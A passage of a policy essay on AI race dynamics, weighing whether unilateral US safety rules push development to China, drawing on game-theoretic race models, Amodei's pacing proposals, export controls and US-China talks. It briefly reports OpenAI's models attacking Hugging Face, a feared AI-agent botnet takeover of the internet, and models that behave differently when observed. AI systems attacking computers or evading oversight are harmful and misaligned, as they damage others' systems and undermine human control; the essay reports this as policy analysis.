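The loss of customers may be larger. A foreign company that lost access for 18 days has a good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, since no government can switch off a copy on the company's own computers. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI use had already risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025.

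American catastrophe rules can't have caused that rise in Chinese models' share, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. The rise does show how quickly customers can switch. But Chinese developers gain less from it than the share suggests, because people can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

### Whether Chinese AI would be more dangerous

Amodei expects a Chinese lead to be more dangerous as well as bad for American power. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that projects linked to the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". In the test described earlier, a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did, which supports his view on misuse. There is less evidence on loss of control, and American companies have not prevented every such risk, since OpenAI's models caused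 the security incident at Hugging Face.

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Sheehan counts over half a dozen, beginning in 2021 with rules on algorithms that recommend content, followed by rules on deepfakes and, in 2023, generative AI. Before releasing a model to the public, a company must screen its training data and test the model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Newer rules cover labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and jobs lost to AI.

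These rules don't directly address catastrophic risk. A model could pass the test on political questions and still give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The 2023 regulation also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, discusses weapons and the loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

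Chinese regulators nevertheless already have much of what a catastrophe rule would need. They know which companies have models, have tested those models for years, and can stop a release. Adding questions about biological weapons would be easier than creating a testing system from nothing. Chinese officials have also called for more oversight. Xi Jinping did so at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China's ambassador to the United Nations asked in September for international "guardrails", but neither speech committed China to a specific limit.

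The comparison with the United States is closer than Amodei suggests. American law requires little more than disclosure, so the safer behaviour of American models is due more to the companies' choices than to the law. The companies could change those choices if rivals put more pressure on them.

Nobody has measured how dangerous a month of Chinese development is compared with a month of American development. The more dangerous Chinese development is by comparison, the more harm is done when development moves there. But if Chinese progress depends on copying American work, American restraint also slows the more dangerous development, which strengthens the case for it. In the example where the leader ran at half speed for a year, the slowdown abroad added 42% to the safety gained at home, assuming development was equally dangerous in both countries. If Chinese development is twice as dangerous,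 the slowdown abroad adds 84%.

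## How rivals respond to one country's restraint

The calculations so far have left out how a rival government might respond when it sees another country slow down. It could relax its own rules, keep them or tighten them.

Economists call two parties' efforts strategic substitutes if more effort by one makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to do more. Emissions cuts are usually substitutes. The dykes of Anarchia are complements up to the height the less willing neighbour wants.

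A rival adds to leakage if it responds to one country's restraint by becoming less cautious, and reduces leakage if it becomes more cautious. Suppose a unit of caution lowers risk by the same amount in either country. If the rival gives up 0.3 units for every unit the first country adds, leakage is 30%. If the rival adds 0.2 units, leakage is −20%, and the rule lowers risk more than it would if the rival didn't respond.

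If accidents in two countries are independent, each country's restraint removes slightly more risk when the other is also careful, which makes their caution weak complements. A race complicates this because caution also slows a country's development.

### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

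A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The risk in equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

- **No team knows any capability, even its own.** Every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.
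- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability c chooses c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Every team knows all the capabilities.** The winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, which means that giving up all safety is worth half the full range of capability.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
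|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more enmity between teams never lowers the risk of catastrophe, and more teams usually raise it. Public information about capabilities usually raises it too. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. Public information can be safer, however, if enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins.

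The formula for public information also shows how strict a unilateral rule can be before it raises the risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading country's capability is 0.6 above its rival's. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, and the risk is 40%. If a law then requires the leader to choose 0.8, the rival can win with any safety level below 0.2. It prefers an almost 20% chance of success to certain defeat, so the risk rises to 80%.

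In general, if the law requires a safety level s and the lead is Δ, the rival can win with a chance of success just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The rival therefore does better by cutting corners to win whenever s is greater than Δ/e. Without a law, the leader would have chosen exactly Δ/e, so in this model any binding unilateral rule lets a less careful rival win.

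A wider lead or less enmity removes the problem. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.6 or less, the leader chooses complete safety even without a law. But if a rule used up half of that lead before the final race, then at enmity 1 the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the risk would rise from 40% to 70%.

### When luck affects who wins

These harsh results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. In their version, a state's chance of winning is:

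1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the winner is random. A state with a lead of 0.2 in score wins 73% of the time when m is 5 and 98% of the time when m is 20. A state gains more by cutting corners in a more decisive race, so such races are usually more dangerous.

The same unilateral rule has very different effects in this version. In the table, enmity is again 1, the capability lead is 0.6 and information is public, and the rival chooses its best response.

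| Safety level required of the leader | Risk if m is 5 | Risk if m is 10 | Risk if the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 42% | 51% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 47% | 60% |

When m is 5, the rule requiring a safety level of 0.8 lowers the leader's chance of winning from 71% to 64%. The rival's safety level rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, because it is no longer so far behind that it can win only by taking extreme risks. The leader's caution and the rival's are therefore complements here. Leakage is still about 48%, since the rival wins more often and remains much less careful than the leader.

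Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that, in their main simulation, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear.

The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of private information. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping to discourage the United States, but the Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But the United States built most of its missiles after that discovery and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can explain only part of the build-up.

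Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either state's tests can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses. Both states then invest less in safety because each controls less of the risk, which is the free-rider problem again. This model fits AI better than one in which only the winner is dangerous.

### Laggards that gamble

The racers in these two models choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose repeatedly while they learn about a technology. Each state has a knowledge level from one to three, with a fixed chance of moving up each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at the price of a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches level three can deploy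 the technology safely.

A simplified, one-period version shows when a laggard cuts corners. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster. With a disaster counted as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of e, deploying is better if:

e > d / (w + d)

If the chance of disaster is 10% and the laggard's chance of winning is 30%, it gambles whenever enmity exceeds 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5%, enmity has to exceed 0.67. The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one with a real chance of winning, while a state that is hopelessly behind usually waits.

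A leader that slows down can raise or lower the risk. If the rival had no hope of winning before, a narrower gap may tempt it to gamble. If it was already gambling, catching up can make it more careful, because it can now compete using technology it understands. The leader also changes its behaviour, sometimes deploying a riskier version to end the race before a reckless rival causes a disaster.

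Better safety technology can also raise the overall risk of disaster, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one of two states is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. If the chance is above about 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version. Research that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

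The result that sharing safety research can backfire depends on states having a safer version to fall back on and learning more by waiting. It doesn't apply to states already deploying their most dangerous technology, because better safety can only help in that case. Highly hostile states are more likely to be in that position, so sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between them than between moderate rivals.

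### Rivals that fear losing control

None of these models includes a rival that stops out of fear of its own AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that the harm from losing control of superintelligent AI is many times larger than the gain from winning. Two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A pausing state creates no risk of catastrophe and can still win, but is less likely to.

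The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which a lead greatly raises the chance of winning. The figures show how large the harm must be, as a multiple of the gain from winning safely, for each state to prefer pausing.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Either state in an even race** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both choose the same** | Always pauses | 1.4 |
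| **Laggard in the same race** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Each state is more willing to pause if its rival pauses, so pauses are strategic complements. In an even race where the harm is 5, it is stable for both states to race or for both to pause. If one state passes a binding law to pause, the other's best response is to pause too. In the uneven race, the leader would pause even if its rival kept racing once the harm exceeded 1.4, and the laggard would follow once the harm exceeded 3.6.

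Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to less than 6% because the careful leader still wins most of the time. Leakage is about 29%. The leader's main loss is in power, as in the national test described earlier.

These results hold only if each state believes the danger is large. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading, but most of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters and Western governments, so it gives little indication of how Chinese leaders see the danger.

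In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model, firms keep earning more as their capabilities grow, until a disaster ends all profits. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms will always race if the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold, but the follower races until it catches up, and both slow down only after that. If countries compete the same way, China would eventually match an American slowdown, but only after the United States had lost its lead or safety research had caught up.

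Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. If firms can hide their latest systems until release, a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so they can use information only to compete, whereas firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to detect and respond to cheating.

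In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had paired participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Being ahead made them more careful. Their first-round choices predicted their later ones.

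These findings suggest that restraint can spread but is hard to maintain. A country that slows down encourages its rival to be careful, both by setting an example and by improving the rival's relative position. But its own position worsens, which tempts it to abandon restraint. The patterns come from exploratory analyses, and participants in an experiment face far smaller stakes than governments do.

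### Slowing down at the wrong time

A unilateral rule can raise total risk even if the rival doesn't react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a follower that always develops at full speed. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to cover it at full speed. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. It learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops.

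If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader stops for 12 months but continues its safety research, the risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a pause of the same length by both countries. But two other rules make things worse:

| Rule for the leader | Leader's own risk, ignoring the follower | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A ceiling on the risk in any month | 65% | 97% |
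| Research must use models from some months earlier | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world faces two highly capable and dangerous programmes for longer. The second rule resembles Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, so his proposal might be much less useful if one country adopts it alone than if two adopt it together.

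The percentages are illustrative, because Gan took the 75% and several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The results depend even more on the main version's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' programmes, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%.

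### What the race models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also uses a two-player model, but notes that private companies and smaller states may be in the race too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

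This omission probably makes unilateral rules look worse than they are, because a national law can also reduce competition among domestic developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with public information, the risk was 67% with five teams and 42% with two. If four of the five teams were American and a law made them act as one, it could greatly reduce the risk even if China changed nothing.

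In Gan's analysis, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap with the leader each month, but a spy who stole the leader's best model could close most of it in a day. The leader would then lose the 12 months it expected to have, perhaps without knowing it.

Models of a race for a single prize also leave out gradual gains. Developers earn money from each generation of AI systems, and countries gain economic and military advantages before the race ends. A government may therefore see a short delay as a loss even if it doesn't change who finishes first, or find second place tolerable because it still shares in the benefits.

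Governments aren't single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. A rival that expects the next president to repeal a law has less reason to respond to it.

### Leading by example or holding back

Some people think a country should restrain its own developers first and invite others to follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, the belief that rivals will race regardless is partly self-fulfilling. Sunstein likewise expects domestic rules to encourage other countries.

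One country's restraint can reduce a rival's fear of being left behind. It also makes the country's warnings about the risk more credible, because a country that gives up some of its lead presumably believes them. And it shows that developers can follow a rule and survive, which makes the rule easier to copy.

The opposing view is that a country's restraint benefits its rivals, so it should get something in return. In the two-country example from the start, B does best by free riding if A adopts the rule unconditionally. If A promises to adopt the rule only if B does, B gains $2 billion by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins.

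The threat to hold back works only if B believes it. If the rule burdened A so little that it would gain by acting alone, B would know that A had little reason to wait. Threatening to withhold a light testing law therefore gives the United States little leverage, because the law would benefit it even if no other country adopted one, and delay leaves Americans at risk. A strict pacing law gives it more leverage, because the United States might refuse to adopt that law alone.

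Cold War history offers evidence for both sides. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, without a treaty. But relations were already improving quickly, and both governments had their own reasons to want these weapons under tighter control.

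Other unilateral steps worked less well. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined an international ban in 1972 but then expanded a secret weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that part of this programme was in closed cities missing from most maps. A rival can publicly adopt a rule while secretly breaking it, which would be a serious danger with AI systems that a company uses only internally.

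The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best example in favor of keeping something to bargain with. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits. Deployment began in 1983, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles of that range. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 may have mattered as much as the deployment.

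A leading country can also offer rivals something other than its own restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side gains more by continuing it than by breaking it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that forgo nuclear weapons similarly get help with peaceful nuclear technology. A leader that can share technology could therefore adopt rules that benefit it whatever its rivals do, and still have something to bargain with.

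## Rules designed to limit leakage

A government that fears leakage can redesign its rule instead of dropping it. Trade penalties and chip controls can reduce how much development moves abroad, and safety methods that rivals adopt can make that development less dangerous. If a matching law or a treaty also slows the rival, the leading country keeps its lead.

All of these ideas came up in the American debate of autumn 2026, which began with a proposal from Amodei.

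### Amodei's two essays

In January 2026, Amodei accepted the leakage objection. He thought it fundamentally impossible to slow AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. By September he had changed his mind, because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

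Amodei's answer to the leakage objection depends on how the burden on developers grows over the three steps of his plan. The first step, embedded evaluators, slows developers very little. Outside testers such as METR would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would adopt common limits on the rate of progress, and he thinks some of that coordination would need government help to be legal. Only the third step includes authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

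In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned the plan into five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Amodei again rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

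Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Johnson and Bessent warned that slowing down would give China the lead. Others doubted Anthropic's motives. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire about an earlier Anthropic policy paper accused the company of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would entrench its market position. It also objected to regulating American companies first and negotiating with China afterwards. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for asking too little, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

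Suspicion of Anthropic's motives has some basis, because limiting every company's speed tends to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. But a self-interested company can still propose a rule that works. A better test than motive is whether the rule would bind Anthropic as tightly as its competitors and whether someone outside the company would check compliance.

The plan could also leak inside the United States. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht notes that some frontier companies don't support pacing, and says that one major defector would leave almost as much risk as before. His estimate is too pessimistic if accidents are independent, because each company's restraint then removes some risk. It is more accurate if the danger depends on whichever company is furthest ahead. Either way, a national law could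 bind the defector, unlike a voluntary pact.

### Rules that tighten when rivals match them

A conditional rule has a mild part that applies at once and a stricter part that takes effect only if rivals do something similar. The European Union tried this with greenhouse gases. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, it promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, and to 30% below if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The offer didn't persuade them to pledge what the EU judged to be enough, so the EU kept the 20% target and avoided making the larger cuts alone.

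Matching makes a stricter rule worthwhile for each country. In the earlier example of a testing law, a country with a 4% benefit share stopped after two days of testing because a third day would have cost it $6 billion and given it $4 billion in benefits. Suppose a rival promises to match every extra day. Each extra day at home then produces two days of testing worldwide, which is worth $8 billion to the country, so it would test for four days. Both countries' developers also lose the same amount of time, so neither gains on the other.

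Under this design, the strict part may never take effect. A rival can keep the world at the mild level by refusing to match the strict one, and domestic opponents of the rule can write conditions that no rival would meet.

A law could instead start strict and loosen if a rival gets close. Suppose it requires a 60-day wait for each generation of models, and companies build two generations a year and do nothing useful while they wait, so they lose four months a year. If the American lead is six months, China keeps its pace, and the law suspends the requirement once the lead falls to three months, the requirement can stay in force for nine months. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 had a clause of this kind, which allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

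The best objection to both versions is that somebody has to measure how advanced the rival's models are. A Chinese company can keep its best model private, and American companies that dislike the wait would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how close China is. A trigger based on tests of released models would be harder to manipulate, but it would react late if the rival's unreleased models were much better.

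### Clubs and border charges

In climate policy, a club is a group of countries that adopt a common standard and penalise countries that stay outside. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus modelled one in a world of 15 regions. Members charged at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no stable club achieved more than minimal emissions cuts. With a tariff of a few percent, nearly every region joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff couldn't keep every region in the club.

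Strict clubs are harder to sustain because complying costs more while the penalty for not complying stays the same. If emissions cuts grow in proportion to the carbon price, quadrupling the price raises a country's costs about 16-fold.

The two-country table from the beginning shows that a small penalty can be enough to change a country's choice when a rule is cheap. Once A has made its rule, B gains $4 billion a year by doing nothing and $2 billion by making the rule too. If doing nothing brings a penalty that costs B more than $2 billion a year, B does better by making the rule. A then gains $2 billion instead of losing $2 billion.

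An AI club would do more against relocation than against overtaking. If the United States and its allies sold advanced chips and cloud services only to countries with testing rules like their own, a country that regulated less to attract American developers would lose access to the hardware those developers need. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei made a related proposal in an earlier essay, calling for a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access. Countries would qualify by being democracies, so the coalition would give them no reason to regulate AI unless it added a safety condition.

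Trade penalties are much weaker against China. Chinese companies sell the United States roughly $400 billion of goods a year. Even if they bore the whole cost of a 5% tariff, they would lose $20 billion, or about 0.1% of China's national output. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to give up a chance to lead in AI to avoid that loss, and American tariffs on many Chinese goods have been far above 5% for years. Nordhaus's club worked in his model because a modest carbon price costs a country little, but a country that adopts a pacing law could lose its position in the world.

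China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A general tariff on outsiders would break world trade rules, and Nordhaus accepted that those rules would have to change.

A border charge is a more modest measure that removes unregulated producers' advantage in the regulated market without trying to force anyone to join. The European Union's charge took effect in January 2026. Companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity owe the European carbon price for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The EU is withdrawing free permits from the same industries at home. Such charges reduce leakage but can't eliminate it, because European exporters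 still face untaxed competitors in other markets, and foreign producers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

The AI equivalent of a border charge is a testing rule that covers every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is, as the EU's AI Act does. Under such a rule in the United States, a Chinese developer would gain no advantage in the American market by skipping the tests, although it still would in Brazil or Indonesia. American customers would lose access to some models. The design also fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, while goods subject to a border charge have to pass through customs.

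### Export controls while the leader slows

Export controls are meant to slow the rival directly. In his September essay, Amodei asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Mowshowitz reports that the second essay supports three export-control bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would make it easier to find out where exported chips end up.

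Rhodium Group argues that if AI that builds its own successors is powerful and dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of its development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

The simple model of a rival that copies the leader shows what controls could add. In that model, the rival made 0.4 months of progress each month from its own research, plus 0.1 months for every month it was behind the leader. Suppose controls cut the progress from its own research to 0.2 months and take effect when the leader is six months ahead.

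| | No controls | Controls that halve the rival's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Lead left after a year in which the leader runs at half speed | 2.5 months | 3.9 months |
| Rival's progress in that year | 9.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Time for the rival to draw level if the leader stops | 9 months | 14 months |
| Speed at which the leader keeps a six-month lead | Full speed | 80% of full speed |

The controls therefore let the leader slow to 80% of full speed without its lead shrinking, but the lead would still shrink if it halted.

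A rougher calculation, using the earlier exchange rate between compute and time, gives a similar result. If strict enforcement doubled the American advantage in compute, as Rhodium Group projects for 2027, it would add about four to seven months to the lead. Amodei's proposed wait could use up four to six months a year, so the controls would offset about a year of waiting. After that, further waits would shrink the lead again, because the controls add to it only once.

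American chip companies lose sales under this policy, and its opponents argue that it will also fail in the long run. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was among those who said that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. This objection is serious because the future American advantage depends heavily on China's own chip production. But Rhodium Group notes that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips. If it will keep trying no matter what the United States sells, looser controls would give up time now for a dependence that may not last.

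Chip shortages could also make Chinese AI less safe. A company with few chips may use nearly all of them to match its rivals, leaving few for testing its models. Controls would then reduce AI development in China but make the development that remains more dangerous.

### Sharing safety methods or paying for them

The theory of weakest-link goods implies that countries should help the laggard. This help lowers leakage by making foreign development less dangerous. In the earlier example, half of the displaced work reappeared abroad at twice the danger. If American help made that work as safe as work at home, the leakage rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

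Spending money to help foreign laboratories reduce risk can be as good value for Americans as a rule at home, because removing a risk of extinction protects them equally whether the laboratory is in California or Hangzhou.

Two earlier programmes worked well. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, and the programme deactivated more than 7,500 warheads. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 the rich members agreed to pay the extra costs of the phase-out for poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

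But leading Chinese AI companies mostly aren't short of money, as Russia and the poorer members of the Montreal Protocol were. They would resist a strict rule for fear of losing ground to the United States, and no realistic payment would make up for that. A company that receives a grant for safety tests can also cut its own testing budget and buy more chips. And Congress seems unlikely to vote to pay Chinese AI developers while American companies pay for their own tests.

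Sharing methods avoids most of these problems. The United States could share test questions, ways of detecting when a model behaves differently under observation, and reports of what went wrong in past incidents. The main objection, as with published alignment research, is that some methods also improve the product, so it makes sense to start with tests and incident reports. The United States would also give up so little by sharing these that it would gain even if it attached no conditions.

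### Beijing's reply and a bargain over second place

China's government rejected Amodei's plan within days. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The foreign ministry described calls for pacing as "fearmongering". In the Global Times, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang argued that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while also wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

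These replies are weak evidence of what China would do if it faced a concrete offer, because a government that meant to bargain hard would say much the same at the start. In the interview with Leicht, Scott Singer thinks the reaction reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state prefers to pause once it believes the danger is large enough.

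Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take Xiang's complaint seriously. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States has to aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get one. Throttling presumably means using economic pressure to hold back Chinese AI, mainly by restricting its supply of compute. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes an exchange in which the United States gives up throttling and both countries accept pacing.

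Some illustrative numbers show why the deal needs both parts. Suppose China's leaders score the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Racing freely | 4 |
| Pacing on equal terms | 3 |
| Racing while short of chips | 1 |
| Pacing in permanent second place | 0 |

If the United States makes no threat, China prefers racing freely to any deal. If the United States threatens to throttle China's chip supply but offers only permanent second place, China still refuses, because it would rather race while short of chips than accept that position. China agrees only when the threat is real and the deal offers it equal standing.

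The threat has weaknesses. The United States already restricts the most advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten, although it can still offer to lift the restrictions. China can respond with its own controls on rare earths. If China's chip industry grows enough that throttling does little harm, racing without American chips may be worth 3.5 to China, which would then no longer have a reason to accept.

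It is hard to win support for equal terms in Washington too. Trump and Johnson want to keep the American lead, and a deal that let China catch up would end it. Many Americans might still prefer such a deal to the alternatives, since it would not leave the United States behind China.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Before 2026, the best-known agreement on AI between the United States and China covered only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them.

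Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in September 2026, when Xi came to Washington. Beforehand, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). A headline in The Business Times, *'Under human control'* (2026), described Xi as urging safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted them.

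The official texts nevertheless record two agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls super intelligence, and a communication channel for incidents. Another exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two agreements and puts the next round in November.

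Neither text limits what either country may build. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A hotline does nothing about leakage, though it can prevent a misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents accidentally attack the other's computers and the victim suspects the other government. Each government also has a reason to stay silent about an incident that would embarrass one of its leading companies.

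The dialogue may matter more. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. That would be a first step towards sharing safety methods, and it could also give Chinese officials the evidence of danger that Singer thinks might change their position.

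Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The result so far matches Campbell's prediction before the September summit, in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

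### Whether chip controls get in the way of a deal

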